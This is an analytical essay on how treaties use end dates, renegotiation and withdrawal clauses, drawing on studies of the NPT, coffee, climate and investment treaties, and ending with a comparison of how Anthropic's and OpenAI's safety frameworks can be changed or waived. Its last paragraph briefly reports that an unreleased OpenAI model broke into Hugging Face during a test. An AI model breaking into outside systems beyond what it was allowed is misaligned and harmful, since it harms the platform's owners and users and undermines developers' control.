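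Learning is harder when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which Koremenos calls noise. If harvests can raise or lower each state's income by 40 in any year, a state that receives 30 can't tell whether the cause was the agreement or the harvest. Renegotiation then takes as much effort as before but is less likely to correct the terms. The model therefore predicts more end dates when the agreement's own effects are uncertain, and fewer when there is more noise. A coder who recorded only that a field was "unpredictable" would combine two causes that have opposite effects on the use of end dates.

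Koremenos applies the model to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which originally ran for 25 years. *Networked Nonproliferation* reports that the United States' European allies demanded the limit because they worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies. The parties held review conferences every few years, and some of the allies' fears proved groundless, such as the fear that the treaty would obstruct European integration. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. The model predicts this sequence, and the allies' reasons for wanting a time limit are better evidence for the model than the limit alone. But after 25 years states had built their policies around the treaty, which gave them another reason to keep it.

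Coffee exporters faced a different kind of uncertainty because market conditions kept changing. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the dispute would have been intractable without an end date. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the first agreement to 30.8% under the last.

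The coffee case supports the claim that an end date can help states reach an agreement, but it doesn't match the 2001 model exactly. In that model, the parties renegotiate because they have learned more about the agreement's effects, while their relative bargaining power stays the same. African coffee producers gained larger quotas at least partly because their production had grown, so their bargaining position had changed.

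The coffee agreements also show why an agreement's lifespan is a poor measure of its success. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared how long American treaties and executive agreements (which bypass the Senate's treaty procedure) remained on the government's list of treaties in force. Koremenos objected that many of the agreements that disappeared had expired on schedule and the parties had often replaced them. She compares an expired agreement to a course of medical treatment that stops because the patient has recovered. To tell success from failure, a coder needs the planned end date, the actual end date, and a record of any successor agreement.

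A permanent treaty may also require very little. Koremenos argues that the short coffee agreements required more change from the United States than the permanent convention against racial discrimination, whose terms are vaguer. That comparison is debatable because it sets trade policy against civil rights, but it is true that a treaty's duration doesn't measure how much it requires.

### How long should the term be?

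Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, extends the argument to events that nobody can foresee or control when a treaty is signed. She predicts that states will use limited duration more when uncertainty is greater or they are more averse to risk, and less when it is more burdensome. The same reasoning suggests that the best duration is shorter when uncertainty is greater and longer when bargaining is more burdensome.

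A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. It is a simplification, not Koremenos's own model. Let k be the cost of negotiating an agreement and T its length in years, so that the parties spend k/T a year on bargaining. Suppose the terms suit everyone at signature, and the loss from outdated terms then grows by v each year. It reaches vT by the end and averages vT/2. The average yearly loss is therefore

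k/T + vT/2

A longer term lowers the first part and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −k/T² + v/2, to zero gives the length with the lowest loss:

T = √(2k/v)

With a bargaining cost of 8, the best term is four years if v = 1 and two years if v = 4. The table shows the yearly loss for several lengths.

| Length of term | Yearly loss, v = 1 | Yearly loss, v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.5 | 10 |
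| 2 years | 5 | 8 |
| 4 years | 4 | 10 |
| 8 years | 5 | 17 |

When conditions change four times as fast, the best term is half as long. If the cost of bargaining rises from 8 to 32 instead, the best term doubles. Even with the best term, states lose more in an unstable field. The lowest loss in the right-hand column is twice the lowest in the middle column.

The formula assumes that the parties keep renegotiating forever, which fits the coffee agreements better than the NPT. It also leaves out risk aversion and treats k as fixed, which is doubtful. In a random sample of agreements, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements with end dates and other short-term agreements. This fits Fearon's argument that parties bargain harder over longer-lasting terms. If a shorter term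 lowers k by making each negotiation easier, the best length is shorter than the formula suggests. But the finding doesn't prove that end dates speed up bargaining, because negotiators may choose them for subjects that are already easier to settle.

### Testing the explanation

Koremenos tested her 2005 predictions on a random sample of agreements and reported that they "strongly survive". To code uncertainty as high, coders had to argue that shocks could substantially change how the gains were divided, or that it was very uncertain how the agreement would work in practice. In the later COIL sample, 60% of agreements met that threshold. This partly answers Duffield's objection about measurement, because the test compares agreements with high uncertainty to those with less.

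The test still treats each agreement as largely independent of earlier ones. Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam questioned this when they reanalyzed the data in *Design in Context* (2014). They found that earlier agreements between the same states also predict whether a new agreement has a limited duration and an exit clause. The parties' history therefore helps explain these clauses, along with uncertainty about the subject.

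This weakens the original result but does not overturn it. If states with a long history of agreements also tend to cooperate on more predictable subjects, or on less predictable ones, an analysis that omits the history will attribute some of its effect to uncertainty. The effect of past agreements could itself have more than one explanation. States may have learned from an earlier agreement how far they can trust each other, which would fit Koremenos's emphasis on learning. Or their lawyers may have reused the old final clauses, in which case nobody reconsidered the length of the term.

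American food aid to Taiwan shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. The two governments concluded four agreements in little more than a decade. If COIL's sample included all four, they would look like four independent decisions to limit duration, although the governments may have made that choice only once. They changed the list of commodities, dropping tobacco and tallow from some later agreements, and wrote increasingly precise conditions, but negotiators can rethink the substance of an agreement and still reuse its end date.

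Laurens provides separate evidence that relations between the parties matter. She found that countries with closer ties had fewer tools for adapting their agreements. This supports the view that states make treaties adaptable because they are unsure of each other, rather than because they expect a long and friendly partnership. Reviews and amendment procedures seem to be partly a protection against unfamiliar partners, which COIL's measure of uncertainty about an agreement's consequences wouldn't fully capture.

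### The climate negotiations

Records of negotiations can sometimes show why negotiators chose a clause, which a correlation can't. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, followed the climate talks from 1995 to 2001 using meeting summaries, national proposals and interviews. He looked for signs that governments saw uncertainty as an obstacle and wanted flexibility because of it.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited industrialized states' emissions to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels. It used five-year commitment periods, the first from 2008 to 2012, so that governments could renegotiate targets as the science and technology changed. It also required reviews based on the best available scientific information, which was almost the only provision that every delegation's proposal had called for.

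Kyoto also gave states what Thompson calls "means flexibility," a choice of ways to meet a fixed target. A government could cut emissions at home, plant forests to absorb carbon, pay for projects abroad or buy credits from another industrialized country. The European Union (EU) wanted a mandatory list of policies, but the final text offered the list only as examples.

Thompson finds that concern about uncertainty explains the 1997 result quite well. Governments also wanted to save money, but that doesn't explain why the EU accepted the strictest target, an 8% cut, while arguing against unrestricted use of the cheaper ways to meet it. Oil exporters' agreement is harder to interpret. Saudi Arabia repeatedly cited uncertainty as a reason to gather more information before negotiating, so a coder who used such statements to measure uncertainty would partly be measuring a bargaining tactic.

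After 1997, governments learned more about what their targets would cost. Those facing higher costs, including Japan and Canada, pressed for more generous credit for forests and farmland, and for unlimited use of emissions trading and foreign projects. They got most of what they wanted at meetings in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001.

Kyoto's rule on entry into force helps explain why. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by industrialized countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's emissions. The United States, with 36.1%, abandoned the treaty in March 2001, leaving 63.9%. Without Russia's 17.4%, the total would have been 46.5%, which was too little. Russia threatened not to ratify, and its annual allowance for carbon absorbed by forests rose from 17.6 million to 33 million tons. Overall, the new credits reduced the average emissions cut from 5.2% to about 2%. The targets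 in the treaty did not change, so a coder comparing only those figures would miss the renegotiation.

Thompson's evidence supports the uncertainty conjecture for 1997, but for 2001 it points mainly to compliance costs and bargaining power. A study that looked only at outcomes would count both years as support, because uncertainty was high and the rules were flexible each time. The same correlation can therefore have different causes even within one treaty's history, though one set of negotiations can't show how often this happens.

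Thompson also suggests a more precise version of the conjecture. States should want provisions for changing the agreement together when uncertainty affects all of them, as with the basic science of climate change. They should want ways to adjust individually when it affects some states more than others, as with the cost of particular policies. Researchers could test this on coded treaties if they recorded which states were uncertain as well as how uncertain those states were.

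### When do states renegotiate?

A renegotiation clause shows that the parties expected to need new terms, but not that they ever negotiated any. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) followed 2,043 bilateral investment treaties that entered into force between 1962 and 2007, recording for each year up to 2010 whether the parties had renegotiated. Because almost all of these treaties become open to withdrawal or renegotiation after a set number of years, differences in their clauses can't explain much about which ones were renegotiated.

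About 60% of the 177 renegotiations they identified produced a new treaty, and the rest produced a protocol amending the old one. Counting both makes sense because a short protocol can matter a great deal. Sweden and China's 1984 treaty, for example, had no rules for settling disputes with investors until a 2007 protocol added them.

Renegotiation was rare, occurring in about 0.6% of the yearly observations, but it became more common over time. Haftel and Thompson argue that states renegotiated because they learned more about what their treaties required. Many governments signed these treaties in the 1990s with little understanding of what the broad wording would require, and found out when foreign investors brought arbitration claims against them. States that faced more claims were more likely to renegotiate, even after controlling for a range of political and economic differences.

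South Africa reconsidered its treaties after European investors challenged its rules on black ownership in mining, although the parties settled that case. Learning could also make governments want stronger treaties. China, which was investing more abroad, began to offer investors stronger protection and access to binding arbitration.

These results support the learning account better than an end date does, because they connect new information to a later change, but the link isn't conclusive. A government that adopts policies foreign investors dislike may attract more claims and also want a looser treaty, even if the claims teach it nothing. A change of government can have a similar effect. *Re-election and Renegotiation*, by Buisseret and Bernhardt, models negotiations in which one government may lose the next election, so its partner has to consider that a successor may not honor the deal.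 The successor may understand the effects of the terms and still reject them because it wants something else.

The data also include only the renegotiations that succeeded. When a treaty stays the same for 20 years, both states may be content, or one may have asked for changes every year and been refused. A state that is refused can threaten to withdraw, but it can't change the treaty by itself. To measure demand for new terms, a researcher would have to record requests and failed talks, which are much harder to find than signed protocols.

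### Who has to consent?

In a bilateral treaty, each state can veto a change, so the one that wants it usually has to offer something in return. In a larger treaty, the voting rule determines how many others a state must persuade to get a change. The NPT let a majority of its parties decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty for everyone. An amendment to its text also needs a majority, but that majority must include all the nuclear-weapon states that are parties, and the amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

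The 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer has both kinds of rule. The parties can "adjust" the schedule for phasing out a substance already covered. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries binds every party. To add a new substance, they normally need an amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. A coder who entered only "amendment procedure: yes" would not record that a state can refuse an amendment but can avoid an adjustment only by leaving the treaty.

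Amending a treaty is a form of bargaining. Even under majority rule, a government that wants weaker terms has to win other states' support, and its opponents know what it is asking for. A party that can change the text alone, as an AI developer usually can with its own framework, doesn't need anyone else's consent, though others may object.

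## How are withdrawal clauses built, and what follows an exit?

A state that cannot persuade its partners to change a treaty can usually leave without their consent. The withdrawal clause sets how soon the state may leave, whether it must give reasons and, sometimes, which obligations continue afterwards. One party's exit ends a two-party treaty, but the remaining parties to a larger treaty normally stay bound to one another.

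### Five types of clause

Helfer reviewed the handbooks of model clauses that the United Nations and other organizations publish for treaty drafters, and found five types of withdrawal clause. A state may leave:

- at any time, as members of the International Monetary Fund can
- only after a fixed number of years, such as the three years in the Paris Agreement
- only at fixed intervals, so that a state that misses one opening has to wait for the next
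- only on a particular occasion, which the treaty identifies by a period of time or an event
- automatically, when it ratifies a later agreement, as happens with some conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO)

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, had also listed silence as a sixth type, which leaves the question of withdrawal to the Vienna Convention. He reasoned that if drafters treated withdrawal clauses as boilerplate, the clauses would be nearly identical, at least within one field. Their variety suggested to him that governments choose them with some care. This argument is only partly convincing, because drafters who simply copied their organization's template would still produce variety across organizations. ILO conventions have followed a template since 1919, and the Council of Europe has its own model clauses.

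Classifying clauses by type is also too coarse for most research, because two clauses of the same type can differ in every other feature. Coders therefore record each feature separately, as in this comparison of three treaties.

| Feature | Paris Agreement | Mine Ban Convention | Geneva Conventions of 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 3 years | None | None |
| Notice period | 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
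| Reasons | Not required | Full explanation required | Not required |
| What can delay the exit | Nothing | The state is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends | The state is in a conflict when it gives notice |

The two war clauses in the bottom row work differently. If a state gives notice in peacetime and is invaded four months later, its withdrawal from the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners and the wounded, still takes effect on schedule. Under the Mine Ban Convention, the same state would remain bound until the war ended. Coding both clauses only as "exit restricted in wartime: yes" would lose this difference.

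A party can also leave the Paris Agreement by withdrawing from its parent treaty, the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, because Article 28 of the Agreement treats withdrawal from the Convention as withdrawal from both. The Agreement's minimum stay of four years therefore holds for a new party only if the Convention's own withdrawal clause offers no quicker way out.

Most withdrawal clauses do not require reasons, and notices are usually letters of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties are the main exception, although they generally let the withdrawing state decide whether its reasons meet the clause's standard. ILO conventions don't require an explanation, but the organization often asks for one and governments often provide it. A dataset should therefore record separately whether a treaty requires reasons, whether the state gave any, and whether anyone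 could reject them.

Coders also have to check how each source uses its terms. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) uses "wait periods" in its introduction for the time after a state gives notice, but later uses "wait period" for the time before a state may give notice. Its example of the later use is the Kyoto Protocol, which had a waiting period of three years and a notice period of one. Canada gave its one-year notice in 2011. "Sunset clause" also has more than one meaning. The paper uses it for an end date for the whole treaty, while research on investment treaties often uses it for a clause that keeps some obligations in force after the treaty has ended.

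### What the two periods do

A notice period and a waiting period both delay exit, but they protect the other parties at different times. Let W be the waiting period, N the notice period and t the number of years since a state joined. The time for which its partners can still count on it is

max(W − t, 0) + N

Under the Paris Agreement, the waiting period (W) is three years and the notice period (N) is one. On the day a state joins, its partners can count on it to stay for at least four years. After two years, they can count on only two more, and after three years, only one. Under a treaty with no waiting period and four years' notice, partners could also count on four years at the start, but a decade later they could still count on four more.

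When a treaty allows withdrawal only at fixed intervals, a short delay in giving notice can bind a party for years. Suppose a treaty renews itself every ten years unless a party gives notice at least one year before the term ends. A party that gives notice on the last permitted day leaves a year later, but one that gives notice a day late is bound for almost eleven more years.

Koremenos and Nau found that treaties that address enforcement problems tend to have longer notice periods, while those that address commitment problems tend to have longer waiting periods.

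When a treaty has an enforcement problem, the danger is that one party leaves by surprise. For example, two neighbors might agree to limit their tanks when either would need nine months of preparation to field more. If one prepares in secret and then gives three months' notice, it has a six-month head start when the limits end. If the treaty requires twelve months' notice, the other side has time to catch up, so leaving suddenly gains nothing. A waiting period would be less useful here, because the temptation to defect doesn't fade after the first few years.

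Solving a commitment problem requires a promise that outlasts the government that made it. If a foreign company is deciding whether to build a mine that will take eight years to pay for itself, it worries more about the next government than the present one. With one year's notice and no waiting period, a new government could leave the treaty a year after taking office. A ten-year waiting period would cover the eight years the company needs to recover its investment, provided it builds soon after the treaty takes effect. Koremenos and Nau also note that the other parties benefit less from a treaty if one of them leaves early.

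The evidence fits both mechanisms, but it is limited. Koremenos and Nau studied 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) notes that Koremenos reports the same pattern in her 2016 book, but the book's sample grew out of the earlier one, so it is not an independent test. Both results also depend on coders having correctly identified the problem each treaty addresses.

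Environmental treaties don't fit the theory well. Long notice periods should be common in them, because each country gains if the others cut pollution while it does nothing. Peacock and his co-authors coded 619 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1994 and 2014, and only about 2% required more than twelve months' notice. About a third required exactly twelve months, just over a quarter required less, and 36% specified no notice period. One could defend the theory by arguing that twelve months is long compared with six. But twelve months is also the Vienna Convention's default, so some drafters may simply have copied it.

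### Do exit terms affect who signs?

Long notice periods could encourage states to sign a treaty by reassuring them that their partners won't leave suddenly. Peacock and his co-authors tested this on signatures from 2004 to 2014 and found that states were more likely to sign agreements with longer notice periods. Their network model accounts for the way one state's decision to sign can depend on how many others have already signed.

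That agrees with the theory, but 2% of 619 is only about a dozen treaties, which can easily share some other attraction that the model does not capture.

Their second result rests on more cases. A state was more likely to sign an agreement if it had already signed many with the same kind of notice period. The researchers suggest that the same officials advise on treaty after treaty, and that approving a familiar clause confirms their earlier advice. People also tend to like what they have seen before. The result could also arise if, for example, a country with a large fishing fleet signs many fisheries treaties that happen to share a template. The model controls for each treaty's subject, but that may not fully account for each country's interest in it.

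As with end dates, then, habit may explain a notice period as well as design does.

Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, found clearer signs of deliberate choice in bilateral investment treaties. They coded 2,536 of them by "effective commitment period", the number of years a treaty would stay in force if one party tried to end it the day after ratification. Some treaties allow exit at any time, others only after an initial period of five years to several decades. The strictest have a termination window and renew automatically if neither state uses it.

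The country whose companies invest abroad usually has more say over an investment treaty's terms, but those terms bind it too. It wants to constrain the government receiving the investment while keeping its own freedom to act. That freedom matters to democracies whose voters may demand new regulation. Germany's nuclear phase-out and Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes both led to expensive claims by foreign investors.

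Huikuri and Shim expected democracies to accept a long commitment only when they distrusted the other government's commitment. Consistent with this, when the investing country was a democracy, the treaty's commitment period was longer the less democratic the partner country was. They found no such pattern when the investing country was an autocracy.

The contrast between the two kinds of investor makes Huikuri and Shim's explanation more plausible. If autocracies receiving investment had simply been weak negotiators who accepted whatever they were offered, autocratic investors should also have obtained long terms from them, unless those investors didn't want long terms. Their explanation, unlike Koremenos and Nau's, also accounts for why one government would want different exit terms from different partners in the same field.

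### What a state still owes after leaving

Withdrawing from a treaty ends a state's future obligations under it, but the state must comply in full during the notice period and remains responsible for any breach it committed before the withdrawal took effect. When Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights in 1999, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept its power to hear complaints about acts before the exit, even if their effects continued afterwards. A state that withdraws also remains subject to customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

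Some treaties go further and keep certain obligations in force after a state leaves. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a departing state remains bound by its financial and contractual obligations. Investment treaties commonly contain survival clauses, which protect investments made before the exit for another ten, fifteen or twenty years.

A survival clause can matter more than the notice period. If a government ends an investment treaty on one year's notice and rewrites its mining law the year after, a company that already owned a mine there could still bring a claim two decades later. Only new investors lose the treaty's protection as soon as it ends. A coder who recorded only the notice period would wrongly describe such a treaty as easy to leave.

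Between 1995 and 2021, states unilaterally terminated 176 bilateral investment treaties, and India alone accounted for 75 of them. In *Strategized Exit*, Wu (2024) finds the use of unilateral termination puzzling because it automatically triggers a treaty's survival clause, while termination by agreement does not.

Wu argues that a unilateral exit can be a bargaining move. Indonesia ended its treaty with Singapore in 2016, which started a ten-year survival period, and the two countries signed a new treaty in 2018. In a study of 473 investment treaties, Wu found that a country receiving investment was more likely to terminate alone after its ranking as a place to do business improved. Foreign companies then want access to its market more, so their governments have more reason to renegotiate.

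The study is less clear about survival clauses, and it doesn't show whether longer ones deter exit. Its abstract links unilateral exits to clauses that pose a longer-term threat to investment relations, while its introduction reports that a better reputation had the strongest effect where the clauses were short.

### How often do states leave?

Helfer reports 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. The withdrawals were from 191 of those treaties, or 3.5%. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. There were more than 32,000 ratifications over the whole period, or about 21 for each withdrawal. Helfer concludes that withdrawals are infrequent but a regular part of treaty practice, and the rate has stayed fairly steady or declined slightly.

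The 1,547 exits in Helfer's original study include some from treaties that opened for signature as early as 1900, whereas the 5,416 treaties all date from after 1945. Some of the exits were therefore from treaties that are not among the 191 abandoned ones, so the two figures can't be divided to get an average of about eight exits per abandoned treaty.

States had left 14% of the treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, and a much smaller share of recent ones. Treaties may have a shelf life, as Helfer suggests, but the older ones had also had more time to lose a member. A treaty from 1947 had had nearly sixty years, while one from 2003 had had a year or two. To separate the effect of aging from that of having had more time, a researcher would have to compare treaties at the same age.

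The count leaves out some of the most famous departures. Helfer excluded treaties with no withdrawal clause, so Indonesia's exit from the United Nations in 1965 and the Soviet bloc's from the World Health Organization (WHO) in the 1950s do not appear. He also excluded notices that states revoked before they took effect. The count therefore omits the United States' notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, which it revoked after getting the changes it wanted to the rules on airline liability.

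### Why do they leave?

Every exit counts as one in these totals, whether a superpower is abandoning an arms treaty or a government is leaving a treaty for routine administrative reasons. Helfer distinguishes four situations, which can overlap.

Some states leave in protest at a rule or an institution. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean countries withdrew from human rights agreements after rulings that in practice abolished their death penalty. Bolivia and Ecuador later left the convention that created the World Bank's arbitration center for investment disputes because they considered the center biased toward investors.

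Other states leave, or threaten to leave, to get their way. The United States left the UN's cultural organization, UNESCO, in 1984 and returned in 2003, after UNESCO had dealt with some American complaints. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept all the new obligations to keep trading on treaty terms with the two largest markets.

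Helfer calls the third situation forced exit. His main example is the European Union's demand in the 2000s that candidate countries end their investment treaties with the United States before joining. The EU later settled for amendments to the offending provisions, and the candidates complied, so the example is better evidence of forced renegotiation than of forced exit.

In the last situation, a state that ratifies a revised ILO or shipping convention may automatically leave the old version, but its overall commitments stay about the same. Counting these cases in a study of backlash against international law would overstate the backlash, perhaps by a lot.

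Schmidt's more recent count, in *Damaged Relations*, is only 572 unilateral exits between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties. He counted a departure only if one state left while the others remained bound, and he excluded coordinated withdrawals. This choice of cases probably explains part of the gap between his total and Helfer's.

### What does leaving cost?

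States that leave an organization often come back. The Soviet bloc countries that left UNESCO and the WHO, and Indonesia after it left the UN, all returned within a few years. They accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation, and often paid part of the dues they had missed. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, many regional powers that leave in the hope of reform return with little changed.

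Schmidt looked for a less visible consequence of exit, the loss of later agreements. He estimates that in the seven years after a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members ratify 7.9% fewer agreements with it.

He used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among members of the treaty with the change among states that never belonged to it. Comparing only the years before and after an exit would not have been enough, because a state that leaves one treaty may have a new government that dislikes treaties in general.

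Suppose, with invented numbers, that members and non-members each ratified 100 agreements with a state in the seven years before it left. In the next seven years, non-members ratify 102 and members 94. If members had followed the same path as non-members, they would also have ratified 102. The shortfall of eight, a little under 8%, is the estimated effect of the exit. The comparison removes the effect of anything that made both groups equally more or less willing to deal with the departing state.

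Schmidt used only the first exit from each treaty, 222 in all, because one exit makes others more likely and states may anticipate the later ones.

Schmidt found no similar effect among non-members. Withdrawals are public, so non-members should also become warier if leaving a treaty gives a state a general reputation for unreliability. He argues that leaving instead damages the state's relationships with the remaining members, who feel the broken commitment directly and have to defend the treaty in public. The effect on members was larger for exits that attracted more attention. It spread to other subjects only when the treaty concerned security or economics, where a departure harms the remaining parties more directly.

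His case study is France's 1966 withdrawal from the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. The other members were angry even though they knew it was coming.

The design's weak point is its assumption that members and non-members would have moved in parallel if nobody had left. Schmidt observes that exits rarely come without warning and usually follow failed negotiations and threats. If a quarrel among the members caused both the exit and the later coolness, comparing members with non-members will not remove the quarrel's effect. A decline that began well before the exit would show up in the earlier data, but a quarrel that came to a head in the same year would be very hard to separate from the exit itself. The departing state may also have lost interest in that group of partners, in which case it did not want some of the missing agreements.

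The estimate is an average over very different treaties. It also covers only formal written agreements, so it can't show whether informal cooperation suffered or made up for the loss. A loss of about 8% is enough to make a government hesitate to leave over a minor irritation, but it would hardly stop one that feared an invasion.

### Leaving the Mine Ban Convention

The five states that left the Mine Ban Convention because they feared a war with Russia followed its withdrawal clause as written. Under that clause, a withdrawal takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, receives the notice. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, so the Secretary-General received its notice on 20 August 2025.

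Coding these exits is simple because all five states used the same clause. Their reasons for leaving are harder to fit into Helfer's four situations. They were not trying to win concessions from the other parties, nobody forced them out, and they did not join a replacement treaty. The nearest category is protest against a rule, but their complaint was about their neighbor. Helfer's typology has no clear place for states whose circumstances have changed, which is odd, since changed circumstances are the theory's main reason for having withdrawal clauses.

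The notice period is supposed to protect the remaining parties from a surprise, but most of them had nothing to fear from Finnish or Polish mines. Unusually, the risk fell on the departing states, since a war that began before the six months ran out would have kept them bound. A government that expects an attack therefore has good reason to give notice early, perhaps before it is sure that it wants to leave. It loses little by doing so, because the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, as South Africa did in 2017 with its notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court.

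Schmidt's results are hard to apply to this case. The Convention is a security treaty and the exits were very public, which in his account should make the damage larger and more likely to spread to other subjects. But he expects security exits to be damaging because they leave the other members exposed, which these mostly did not. His data also end in 2010 and cover only the first state to leave each treaty, not a group that leaves within a few months. A study of these exits with the same seven-year window couldn't be complete until about 2033.

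Ukraine was already at war and could not leave this way. It tried to suspend the treaty instead, but the other parties rejected the attempt. Helfer explains that, as a general rule, a state that tries to withdraw without meeting a treaty's conditions remains a party and may be in breach. If the same reasoning applies to suspension, Ukraine is still bound.

If coders recorded only whether a state had withdrawn, they would enter "no" for Ukraine, just as they would for a party that had never questioned the ban. To capture the dispute, they would also need to record what the state announced, which clause it relied on, if any, and how the other parties responded.

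## What do AI developers' safety frameworks say about changing or waiving them?

An AI developer's own executives or directors can rewrite its safety framework. They have no other parties to notify, whereas a state leaving the Mine Ban Convention does.

In most frameworks, the developer names capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous capabilities, before developing it further. A developer can loosen such a framework by raising a threshold, weakening the safeguards or making an exception for one model.

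Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has two. The *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* exists to meet legal requirements. The table gives each framework's main clauses on change.

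| Question | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a change? | The board, after consulting an outside trust (§4, item 8) | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision (Appendix B) | The legal department runs the process; material changes go to two board-level bodies for oversight (§7.1) |
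| When must the company publish it? | By the day it takes effect (§4, item 8) | Appendix B sets no deadline | Within 30 days, if the change is material (§7.1) |
| Must it give reasons? | No, only a record of the differences (§4, item 8) | Appendix B has no such rule | Yes, for material changes (§7.1) |
| When must it review the text? | No fixed date | At least once a year (Appendix B) | At least every 12 months (§7.2) |
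| Can rivals' conduct alter what it must do? | Yes (§3.4, item 5; Appendix A) | Yes (§4.3) | No clause |

### Who approves a change

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report making that argument. But the board could delete this requirement after consulting the trust, without needing its approval.

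Anthropic may publish a new version of its safety framework on the day it takes effect, so outsiders get no time to object. It announced version 3.0 and put it into force on the same day, 24 February 2026.

OpenAI's process under the Preparedness Framework depends more on its executives. A Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but company leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

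The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, has stricter rules on publication because it requires OpenAI to explain every material change in a public changelog. That requirement does not cover the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

### Exceptions that leave the text alone

Neither company's framework has a general waiver clause, but both leave room for exceptions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" (§4, item 1). The company publishes Risk Reports, which describe its models' dangers and the safeguards in use. Under §3.2, it must either keep to those safeguards or report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. These reports appear every three to six months, so the public might not learn of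 a deviation for half a year.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision to release a model, "including accepting any residual risks" (Appendix B), even if the advisory group has recommended against it. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases (§5.2), though it may redact or summarize where it thinks that necessary. A release over the group's objections would not change the framework's wording, and outsiders would learn of the disagreement only if the company or an employee disclosed it.

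Anthropic's compliance record shows how an exception can turn into an amendment. In October 2024 the company listed several occasions on which it had not met "the full letter" of its first policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. It had also replaced some of the tests named in the policy without amending the text, although one reading of the policy required an amendment. This account is still on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

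The company's explanation is reasonable, since three days hardly matter and rushed tests can miss a model's capabilities. The company also disclosed the lapses itself. But a reader who compared only the two texts would see the longer interval and not learn that the company had just overrun the shorter one.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI still appears to reserve the right to lower its requirements in response to a rival. Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework covers the case in which another company develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area if it:

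- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

These are real conditions, and the public acknowledgment would be embarrassing enough to discourage casual use. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and the two conditions on substance become easier to meet as the rival behaves worse. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's scored 8. The last condition would require OpenAI to stay above 6 if the rival scored 6, but only above 1 if the rival scored 1. The condition on overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but it weakens too, because a second poorly guarded model adds less danger when the first is already available to anyone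 who wants it.

Rivals' releases can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking §4.3. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments" (§4.2). OpenAI could therefore judge its safeguards sufficient partly because of what other companies have released, and §4.2 does not require it to acknowledge this publicly.

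The clause may not last much longer. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also reports early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of the framework's two levels. On 18 August the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

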